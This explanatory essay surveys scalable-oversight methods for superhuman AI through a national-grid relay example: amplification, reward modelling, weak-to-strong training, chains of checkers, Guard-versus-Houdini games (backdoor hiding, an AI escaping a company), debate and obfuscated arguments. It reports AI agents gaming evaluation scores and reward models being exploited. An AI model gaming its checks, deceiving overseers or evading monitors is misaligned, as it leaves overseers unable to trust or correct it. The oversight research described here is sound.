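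Davidad recognises that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long, a problem raised in one of the questions he answers. He hopes that good specifications will be short, and he compares reviewing them to code review at Google, where he says at least three people have looked at each of several billion lines. He wants several people to sign off the specification and automated systems to search it for holes. He also warns that reading a language model's account of a specification is no substitute for understanding the specification, because such accounts are often untruthful. A commenter on his post adds that a system capable enough to find the plan also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. If the specification has a gap, such a system may well be the first to find it.

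The proof also depends on a model of the world. The ceilings for the power line come from equations and measurements, and they can't be relied on if the line sags more in the cold than the equations allow. Davidad proposes using a set of models wide enough to contain something close to reality, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A wider set is more likely to contain the truth, but fewer plans will pass. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he accepts that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence can't cause a catastrophe, and aims instead for guaranteed bounds on the probability of one.

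People disagree about whether anyone can build good enough models. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the proposal, includes the objection that this approach seems unable to produce even a provably safe robot factory. Davidad has put the chance of the plan working in time at about 30%. His programme has since widened its scope. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) allows some estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, provided that they incorporate adversarial training. A reviewer has to stop the computation at some point, and such a guarantee doesn't show how far off the estimate still is.

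Trusting the checking program is a minor problem compared with these two. The program is part of the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for an approval to be sound. But it can be short enough for people to read in full, and a second team can write another checker and run the same proof through both.

### Sorting the grid plan

| Part of the plan | Evidence the reviewer can check | What the reviewer still trusts |
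|---|---|---|
| No crew has two jobs at once | A program compares every pair of bookings | The crew records |
| The switching order never cuts off a hospital | A program follows the order step by step on the network diagram | The diagram |
| Relay software obeys its written requirement | A formal proof | The requirement and the hardware |
| No listed combination of weather, demand and outages starts a cascade | A proof found by a solver | The model of the grid and the list |
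| Demand in 2045 matches the forecast | None before 2045 | The forecast |
| Crews follow the instructions correctly | None in advance | The crews |
| The new grid is worth its cost | None, because this is a value judgement | Whoever makes the judgement |

The fourth row, which contains the relay flaw, is the least certain of the four rows that allow a check. Davidad doesn't expect existing methods to scale well, so he wants powerful AI to guide the search. Engineers might get a proof for one region but not for the whole country.

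The checks in the first four rows are bounded, meaning the reviewer can state beforehand what each one consists of and what a pass would establish. Judging the 2045 forecast is unbounded, because there is always another assumption to question and the reviewer needs almost as much expertise as the forecaster. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) draws much the same distinction for students who use AI in mathematics, between oversight that is bounded and takes little effort and oversight that requires close to the competence needed to do the work.

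### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many hopes for supervising superhuman systems depend on work being *generally* easier to check than to produce. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike have defended this view, and Wentworth has argued against it.

The case in favour starts from examples like 83 and 97, where the producer has to search through many possibilities and the checker looks at only one. The same pattern appears outside mathematics. The thirteenth-century reader who could not follow the air conditioner's design could still have felt that the air was cold. OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion, also fits. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

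But the same test would have missed a poisonous leak. To confirm that a product is good, a checker has to rule out every serious fault, including kinds nobody has thought of, whereas the producer only has to avoid them. A programmer can write a secure program by keeping it simple, but someone given an arbitrary program may never be able to prove it secure. The unformalised manuscripts pose a similar problem for the optimists. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while experts typically need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

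The sceptics seem right about arbitrary products, but a reviewer can limit which products it accepts. The government can tell the planner that it will consider relay settings only if they come with a proof that they meet an agreed specification. The planner then has to do the hard work of showing that the settings are safe. However, the government will turn down some excellent settings that nobody can prove safe, possibly including the ones it wanted a superhuman planner for.

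## Chains of progressively stronger checkers and how errors build up

If nobody can prove that a set of relay settings is safe, the government needs a checker that can judge the settings without a proof. That checker would have to understand the grid better than the engineers do, so they couldn't confirm its verdicts themselves. One way to get such a checker is to build a chain of progressively stronger ones. The engineers begin with system 1, which is weak enough for them to test and correct without help. System 1 helps them check a slightly stronger system 2, system 2 helps them check system 3, and so on until a system is strong enough to judge the relay settings.

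The argument for trusting the last system resembles mathematical induction. It depends on two claims, that the first system is trustworthy and that each trustworthy system can make a slightly stronger one trustworthy. Few people would dispute that engineers can check the first system if it is weak enough. The second claim is harder to defend. A mathematician can repeat a valid step a million times without introducing error, but a training procedure that works 99% of the time will eventually fail if it is repeated enough times.

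### Iterated amplification

People can't directly teach an AI system to answer questions that they can't answer themselves. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes to solve this with iterated amplification, which gives the human teacher copies of the AI system as assistants.

Suppose an engineer must judge whether one region's relay settings could cause a blackout. She splits the question into smaller ones, copies of the current AI system answer them, and she combines their answers. This step is called amplification because the engineer and the copies can answer harder questions together than either could alone. Training then adjusts the AI system to predict the team's final answer directly. In the next round, copies of the improved system answer the smaller questions.

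At first the system answers at random, so the engineer does all the work and the system learns only her simplest answers. She can then use those to build slightly better answers, which the system also learns. If she asks ten subquestions at a time, five rounds correspond to a tree with 100,000 questions at the bottom. If all goes well, the final system behaves roughly like a very large team of copies of the engineer.

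Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real ones, and critics doubt that people always can.

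The safety argument is that everything the final system does comes from human supervision. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that amplification assumes a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Today's models learn most of their abilities in pretraining. A pretrained model would therefore enter the chain with abilities, and perhaps tendencies, that did not come from engineers' supervision.

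More broadly, a critique of Christiano's approach on MIRI's website reports finding no concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts worked at once, because Christiano's answer to one objection tended to make another difficulty worse.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, which relies on checking being easier than producing and so asks people to rate answers instead of writing them. A reward model is trained to predict how a person would rate an output, and its predictions serve as the score in reinforcement learning.

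For the grid, engineers might first train system 1 to list which relays would disconnect after a given fault. They can compare these lists with their own calculations, so they need no AI help to rate them. Next, they train system 2 to design the relay settings for one town, and use system 1's lists to rate its designs. They then use system 2 to help rate system 3, which designs settings for a region. Each assistant has a narrower job than the system it helps to evaluate. In the paper's own example, people can't easily rate an AI system that writes fantasy novels, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose.

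The ratings have to cover everything that matters. If nobody rates how the town's settings affect its neighbours, training may push those effects in any direction. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that one system could propose the list of things to rate while another looks for omissions. As the chain grows, people rely on assistants for more of the evaluation. The paper leaves open whether a narrow assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the system trained with its help. If the mistakes stay bounded and reward modelling works at each step, the induction argument holds.

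### Weak-to-strong training

Chains of this kind are hard to test because nobody yet has a superhuman planner and a way to grade it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

They first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers. The supervisor then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the large model, the student, trained on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

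PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, probably because a large pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge and the flawed labels mostly show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues also tried a chain, which they call bootstrapping. The smallest model labelled data for a somewhat larger one, which labelled data for a still larger one, which labelled data for the final student.

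| Task | Gap recovered in one step | Effect of bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Clear improvement, especially for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Usually about 10% | None |

Bootstrapping helped with chess because students learned well from supervisors close to their own size and badly from much smaller ones. On the other tasks, a smaller gap in size didn't raise the performance gap recovered (PGR), so intermediate models were of little use. The weakest result, on preference data, is the most worrying for a chain of checkers because reward models learn to judge outputs from this kind of data.

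On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement by instead adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

They also give two reasons why real oversight may be harder. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's mistakes. And the pretraining text for the models in the experiment included examples of people doing these tasks well, whereas no text contains the right relay settings for a grid that nobody understands.

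Later work has tried to improve the supervision and identify the method's limits. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak supervisors, token by token, and reports significant improvements. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) finds that a student can surpass its teacher by correcting wrong labels and by extending what it learned to examples the labels covered poorly. The theorems in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trace the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The paper advises against training the strong model too long on weak labels, because the model starts to fit their errors.

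### When errors settle and when they grow

The simplest calculation assumes that one broken link ruins everything above it. If each link holds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a chain of 10 links holds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a chain of 50 holds with probability about 0.61.

That assumption may be right for dishonesty, because a dishonest checker could deliberately approve a dishonest successor. It is too gloomy for ordinary mistakes, which a student can sometimes correct. Let *e*(*k*) be the miss rate of the *k*th checker, and suppose that

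*e*(*k* + 1) = *a* · *e*(*k*) + *b*.

Here *b* is the miss rate the new checker would have even if the previous one were perfect, and *a* is how much of the previous miss rate carries over. If *a* is below 1, the miss rate settles at *b*/(1 − *a*). If *a* is exactly 1, each link adds *b*. If *a* is above 1, the miss rate grows faster with each link until the checker is useless. The table starts from a perfect human check and sets *b* at one percentage point.

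| *a* | Miss rate after 10 links | After 50 links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 26% | The formula passes 100% at the 17th link |

So a chain can be long and still be fairly reliable, provided that each link removes enough of the errors it inherits. Rearranging the definition of PGR gives a rough idea of what *a* might be, since it implies that

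student's error = (1 − PGR) × supervisor's error + PGR × ceiling error.

For a single step, *a* is 1 − PGR, which would be about 0.2 for the best result on the language tasks and about 0.9 for predicting preferences. If the supervisor starts with a 40% error rate and the ceiling error stays at 10%, three links bring the error down to about 10% in the first case and 32% in the second. This assumes that every link behaves the same way, which the mixed bootstrapping results give us reason to doubt.

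The value of *a* depends partly on how closely a student imitates its supervisor. With unlimited data and plain training on weak labels, the student would copy every mistake, so *a* would be 1. Burns and colleagues found signs of this even with limited data: students' agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy could rise early in training and then fall as it fitted the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, though, and the confidence term reduced copying further. Students also copy systematic mistakes more easily than irregular ones, so a supervisor that always ignores what happens when several relays disconnect in sequence makes a mistake that is very easy to learn.

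Reinforcement learning can push *a* above 1, because it rewards the planner for producing more of whatever the checker wrongly approves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces an experiment with Atari games in which a new agent trained against a fixed reward model. The reward model's score kept rising while the agent's actual game score fell sharply.

Correct answers from outside the chain lower *a*, because people can use them to fix inherited mistakes before the next round. But these answers are easiest to get at the bottom of the chain. At the top, where a wrong approval would do the most harm, the engineers may be unable to measure *a* at all.

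### Christiano's reliability amplification

Splitting a question among assistants can produce a very large *a*. Suppose an assistant gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and an engineer combines ten answers that all have to be right. Her conclusion will be wrong about 10% of the time. If the next system learns that 10% error rate and she again combines ten answers, her conclusion will be wrong about 63% of the time.

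Christiano saw this problem and in 2016 proposed a remedy called reliability amplification. Three copies of a system, sampled independently, discuss a decision and each propose an action. Each then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the procedure chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy is bad with probability ε and two good copies can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two are bad, which has probability

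3ε² − 2ε³.

For ε = 1%, that is about 0.03%. Combining ten such decisions then gives a failure rate of about 0.3%, lower than the 1% at the start, so the chain gets both stronger and more reliable. At ε = 5%, however, the same two steps raise the failure rate to about 7%. In this example, the errors shrink only if the starting rate is below about 3.5%.

Even this is close to the best case. If the good copies can't recognise each other's proposals and the group effectively picks at random, the failure rate stays at 1%. The copies also need to be about equally capable, because a much more capable malicious one could steer the others towards a harmful action they don't understand. Their failures must also be independent, which is doubtful for models with similar training.

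Voting also increases the chance of failure when each copy is more likely than not to fail on a particular question. If each copy would overlook the relay flaw with probability 80%, at least two out of three overlook it about 90% of the time. Reliability amplification can remove occasional failures, but it doesn't help when none of the copies understands the grid well enough to find the flaw.

### Engels and colleagues' oversight games

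Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a chain might work from games between AI models. A player called the Guard tries to catch or resist a player called the Houdini, who tries to get past it. They rated both players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

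1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Each model has separate ratings for the two roles in each game, because a model may be better at hiding things than at finding them. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to be flat for models too weak to play it, to rise in a straight line as general ability increased, and to level off once models played as well as the game allows. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, where players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins.

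They then ran four games meant to resemble oversight, fitted lines to the ratings, and calculated how often a chain would succeed against a Houdini rated 400 general points above the first Guard. Each figure uses the number of steps that gives the best result.

| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general ability | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers (Guards) try to identify one secret killer (the Houdini) | Helps both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
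| Debate | Two Houdinis argue opposite answers and a Guard picks one | Helps the Guard, hardly affects the Houdinis | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects the code | Helps both sides, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape a company and the Guard plays its monitor | Helps the Guard, hardly affects the Houdini | 9.4% |

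A judge in Debate would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, which makes its large lead over the rest less impressive. The Backdoor Code result is slightly less alarming than it looks. More capable Houdinis won more often because they were better at writing working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect than the ones weaker Houdinis wrote.

To model a chain, Engels and colleagues divide the general gap into *n* equal steps. The first Guard faces a Houdini one step above it. If the Guard wins, a trusted Guard of that Houdini's strength faces the next one up, and the chain succeeds only if the Guard wins every game. When each extra point of general ability adds one point to both roles, the chance of success is

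*p*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*),

where *G* is the general gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and *D* is the gap between their ratings in the game itself. Take *G* = 400 and *D* = 0, so the final Houdini is far more capable in general but only as good at escaping as the first Guard is at catching it.

| Steps | Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning them all |
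|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 10 | 88.8% | about 31% |

Each intermediate system makes the games easier for the Guards but adds another game that a Guard can lose. Two steps are best here. Smaller steps can't remove the risk, because a Guard loses about 9% of the time even to a Houdini of equal general ability. If the game favours a Houdini of equal general ability, direct oversight in one step is generally best.

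These percentages fall far short of normal safety standards. Engels and colleagues note that American nuclear reactors must have a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year. They add that a company may have to repeat the whole process for later systems. With a 57.7% chance of success each time, its chance of succeeding twice in a row would be only about one in three.

The percentages are not forecasts, though. Engels and colleagues ran each game as a single step, so they didn't observe whether failures at different steps were related. They prompted models to act deceptively and didn't train them to do so, and they accept that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of general ability. They also describe limits specific to each game:

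- Mafia used only one arrangement of players.
- Debate assumed that the debaters really would oppose each other.
- The backdoors were often obvious to humans.
- Playing an escaping AI in a story is very different from escaping.

The tested models, which date from early 2025 or before, ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 on the Arena scale. This spread is only 274 points, so the 400-point results extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The theory also leaves out how engineers would turn a Houdini they caught into the next trusted Guard. A real chain would need this step because catching a deceptive system doesn't make it honest.

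### Critiques of critiques

Engineers can also build a chain without training a new system at each link. One critic reviews the plan, another reviews the first critic's report, and people judge only the last report. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each level of review is easier than the one below it. They compare the process to reviewing a long mathematical proof, where a reader may struggle to find the doubtful step but can assess someone else's claim that step 40 is wrong.

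The first experiment ran the chain with people only. Some of the 32 participants answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Others critiqued those answers by comparing two of them and giving their own, and others compared two of those critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. A third level of critique reached 94%. On an English test, accuracy rose from 49% to 67% over the same levels.

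Answers at the higher levels drew on more people's work, so Wen and colleagues also compared the method with a vote among people doing the same amount of work. In mathematics, a critique of critiques was right 91% of the time, compared with 82% for a vote among five original answers. On civil service questions, the critique of critiques led by about two percentage points. Each test had 64 questions, so the gain from the third level in mathematics was two more right answers.

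The pattern was less steady when people judged critiques by AI models that were better at answering the questions than they were. Wen and colleagues used a small and a large model on two subjects. At the first two levels of critique, people were usually more accurate than the AI outputs they were judging. But their accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four combinations of model and subject, including from 70% to 66% in mathematics with the larger model.

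When AI models did all the reviewing, higher levels often failed to improve on the original answers. As a critic, Qwen2.5 14B chose the right answer 98% of the time when both answers it saw were right, 56% of the time when one was right, and only about 1% of the time when both were wrong. Its higher-level critiques had much the same weakness. These models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may well do better, but a critic that mostly follows what it reads will pass a shared error all the way up the chain.

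The relay flaw would be a difficult case for this method. If neither of the first two reports mentions the cold evening, the next critic has to find the flaw in the original plan with little help from those reports.

### Handing alignment research to AI

Someone has to design the training and tests for every link in the chain. If AI systems improve faster than human researchers can do that work, AI systems could do it too. Engels and colleagues describe a 2023 OpenAI plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which would then help evaluate more capable systems. This approach is easiest to justify when people can measure the result. If an AI system invents a training method, a company can train a model with that method and see whether the model behaves better, without having to trust the system that invented it.

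In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied this idea to weak-to-strong training itself. According to The Decoder, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked largely on their own, with a shared forum and a server that scored their methods by PGR. They beat the human team, but the results vanished in production, according to The Decoder's headline. Anthropic also reports that the agents gamed the score in ways its researchers hadn't anticipated. Both problems show that a method can do very well on the chosen measure without being much use elsewhere.

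Other projects have targeted faults in current models more directly. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias with little human help. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude design training methods and data for ten kinds of failure, including deception (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Anthropic reports improvements on all ten without a loss of general ability. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

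Chen and colleagues measured the success of Claude's methods with public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, rather than relying on Claude's opinion of its own work. They also used benchmarks withheld from Claude during its research, which would expose methods that had only learned to pass the visible tests. They ran Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long adversarial conversations, and tried the methods on models more than four times larger. Another laboratory could repeat such tests without trusting Claude, which would be worth doing because Chen and colleagues did the work in Anthropic's own fellowship programme.

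These are much better grounds for trust than an AI system's report that its research succeeded. But the people who chose the benchmarks had to decide beforehand what deception looks like, and a model could still deceive in ways the tests don't cover. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed. The government in the grid example would have no benchmark that tests whether a critic will report an unfamiliar flaw in a plan that no engineer understands.

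*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) focuses on this less measurable kind of research. It argues that many alignment tasks are "fuzzy", meaning they have no clear standard of success and people make systematic errors when judging them. Even AI researchers that aren't scheming could make mistakes that nobody notices. Correct findings could also support a wrong conclusion if they are combined badly. For example, ten successful benchmark results don't establish that a model is safe to review a national electricity grid.

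Anthropic says that the main bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. For now, people can do much of that design. If they also hand it to Claude because it has become too difficult or too slow for them, they will need another way to check whether Claude's evaluations measure the right thing.

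## Debate between AI adversaries

In a debate, two AI systems of similar ability argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which side won. Unlike in a chain of checkers, where each system has to be trustworthy before it can vouch for the next, the judge doesn't have to trust either debater. Each side gains only what the other loses, so if one lies, its opponent has a motive to expose the lie and may well be able to.

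*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two agents receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, honest debaters will usually win, and training will favour honesty. Debate is a way to reject premise 3 of the regress argument, because the reviewer has to settle only the one point on which the dispute comes to depend.

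### One debate over the relays

Suppose the planner claims that its relay settings won't black out the country in any weather the grid has to withstand, and a critic disagrees. The critic says that on a −18°C evening with the eastern interconnector out of service, the relay on line A would disconnect that line and start a cascade. The planner answers that line A would carry only 920 megawatts that evening, and its relay acts above 1,000. The critic accepts both numbers but says that line B would disconnect first and push another 150 megawatts onto line A. The planner answers that line B's relay waits two seconds before acting, and the surge on that line lasts only one. The critic replies that the plan sets this delay to 0.2 seconds.

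An engineer can now check one number in the table of settings. If it is 0.2, the planner loses, because its defence of line A depended on the longer delay. The engineer hasn't calculated the surge or traced the rest of the cascade, and may not know how. But the planner had every reason to challenge those parts of the critic's account and didn't, so the engineer accepts them.

If the table gives two seconds, the critic loses. This doesn't directly show that the settings are safe on any other evening, so the engineer has to infer that from the critic's behaviour. The critic named a harmless evening even though it would have won by naming a dangerous one. This is better evidence of safety than a clean report from a critic with nothing to gain, as long as the critic could have found a dangerous evening if there was one.

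*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software in which one debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The debaters then argue about a single step that calls a software library, then about the library's documentation, and finally about whether the version in use matches that documentation. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

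### What debate could let a weak judge decide

Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies questions by how much time and memory it takes to answer them. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. When such a judge checks an answer directly, it can settle only questions in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a certificate that the judge can check. With a debate between two perfect players, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation took. Mathematicians believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

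Debate's extra power comes from handling claims that alternate between "for every" and "there is". For example, engineers might need to know whether, *for every* first fault on the grid, *there is* a response by the operators such that, *for every* second fault, the lights stay on. With 1,000 possible faults each time and 50 possible responses, there are 50 million combinations. In a debate, the critic names the first fault, the planner names the response, the critic names the second fault, and the engineers check only that case. A perfect planner wins if the claim is true, because it has a good response to any first fault, and a perfect critic wins if the claim is false, because it can name a first fault that has no good response. Each further choice multiplies the number of combinations but adds only one statement to the debate. With ten choices of 100 options each, the engineers still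 check just one of 10²⁰ combinations.

A commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* doubts that debate can do even a fraction of what people want from it, but thinks it could be a powerful way to give meaning to the logical quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who would win, but notes that few problems naturally come in that form.

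All this depends on both debaters playing perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues object that the original proposal assumes too much by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. A real critic may miss the fatal fault, and the engineers will then work out a case in which the lights stay on.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can exploit its opponent's limits by splitting an easy question into very hard ones. The opponent may know that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged naturally in experiments by Barnes (2020), and they suspect that debates in some settings will tend to drift towards them.

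The standard example is a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. When the honest debater picks a range to challenge, the dishonest one divides that range into ten again. An honest debater who guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of still being in the right range after six rounds.

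A judge who knew about the Miller–Rabin test could simply run it, but the example stands in for harder questions, where the honest side has good evidence that the judge can't assess. In the grid plan, the planner could divide all possible evenings into 1,000 groups and claim that each group is safe. The critic might have strong general reasons to think that settings like these fail on some evening, but be unable to find which one. If the engineers rule for the planner whenever the critic can't name an evening, a dishonest planner wins by hiding the plan's flaws well. But if they rule for the critic whenever it says there must be a flaw somewhere, a dishonest critic can block every good plan.

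*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a form of debate in which the side arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected payoff, even with limited computing time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that it avoids obfuscation by giving up the step-by-step narrowing. Instead, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a software change, that means documenting how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For the relay settings, the document would have to cover every evening. Having to write such a document removes much of the appeal of debate.

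### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also narrow the debate step by step, but change who has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns them probabilities. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the number is too high or too low. The debaters repeat these steps for that subclaim, continuing until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error if the prover named the right direction, and loses the same amount if it named the wrong one.

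Suppose the grid has four regions, and the settings in one of them will cause a blackout. Both debaters know this, but neither knows which region it is. The prover still claims that all four are safe. The estimator gives that claim a probability of 0%, but gives each region a 75% chance of being safe. If the prover picks the north and says that 75% is too low, it has a three in four chance of being right and gaining 25 points, and a one in four chance of being wrong and losing 75. On average it gains nothing, so the estimator has countered a false claim without finding the flaw.

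Now suppose that all four regions are safe and the prover knows it, but a dishonest estimator still gives each one a 75% probability of being safe. The prover can pick any region, say that 75% is too low, and gain 25 points every time, so estimates that work well against a bluffing prover work badly against one that knows the answer.

If people can't judge a whole region directly, the prover divides the region's claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives probabilities for those. If the new probabilities imply that the region is safer than 75%, the prover earns a reward for saying 75% was too low. If they are consistent with 75%, the error must be in the probability of a smaller claim, and the prover can repeat the process on that claim until it reaches one that a person judges.

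Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover wins against any estimator, however powerful, if the prover can answer all the subclaims and its argument is stable (explained below). Soundness means that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that beats it on average, using not much more computation than the prover. The estimator can do this without solving the subclaims, because it only has to choose probabilities whose errors the prover can't predict. In the proof, a standard optimisation method keeps adjusting the estimator's probabilities wherever the prover could tell them from the truth, until few such cases remain.

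An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the current version's authors found and fixed the error.

### Arguments that small doubts can overturn

In the second example, the estimator was off by 100 points for the whole grid but by only 25 for each region. If the prover splits a region into four parts, the error on each part can be as small as about 6 points, and after another split it can be under 2. To compensate, the protocol multiplies the stakes at each level by a number called ρ (rho). If ρ is 4, the stakes grow as fast as the errors shrink. If ρ is only 2, the honest prover's reward halves at every level, and a dishonest estimator can defeat a true claim by doubting everything slightly.

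The stability condition rules out arguments that fail in this way. Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors can occur in any combination. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims lead to only a small doubt about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If 40 of 60 studies do, critics would have to overturn ten of them to remove the majority. If they pick those ten at random, each of the 40 has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, but the conclusion is always overturned. The conclusion is therefore four times as likely to be overturned as any one of those studies, so ρ is 4.

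| When the conclusion holds | Lowest ρ |
|---|---|
| Most studies find the drug effective, and 40 out of 60 currently do | 4 |
| The lights stay on only if all ten safeguards work | 10 |
| The lights stay on unless at least three of the ten safeguards fail | about 3.3 |

If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a claim, the protocol rejects them, even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. But the prover needs only one stable argument, and training gives it an incentive to look for one.

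This restriction matters a great deal for the relays. The claim that none of 1,000 groups of evenings causes a blackout is as unstable as a claim can be, because a single dangerous group makes it false. The protocol takes less work than checking a full written argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each step. A prover could do better with settings that leave a margin, so that the country loses power only if several independent protections fail on the same evening. This kind of debate would therefore favour plans with spare protection over plans that are safe only if every calculation is right. That preference seems good for a national grid, although the government would lose some sound plans.

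The effort needed for these guarantees can also grow quickly. With three levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of at least 1/ρ⁴, which is 1/16 when ρ is 2 but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The estimator must keep its average errors well below that figure, and the bound on its effort grows with the square of the precision required. The bound also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, 4,096 for four and about a billion for ten. These are upper bounds and real debaters might need much less effort, but a practical debate could probably split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

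### Experiments with debate

The first experiment used a program as the judge. Irving and colleagues had two agents compete to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Debate can evidently help a judge a lot even when it sees very little of the image. However, each image has a definite answer, and persuasive language can't sway a classifier, so the experiment provides little evidence about human judges.

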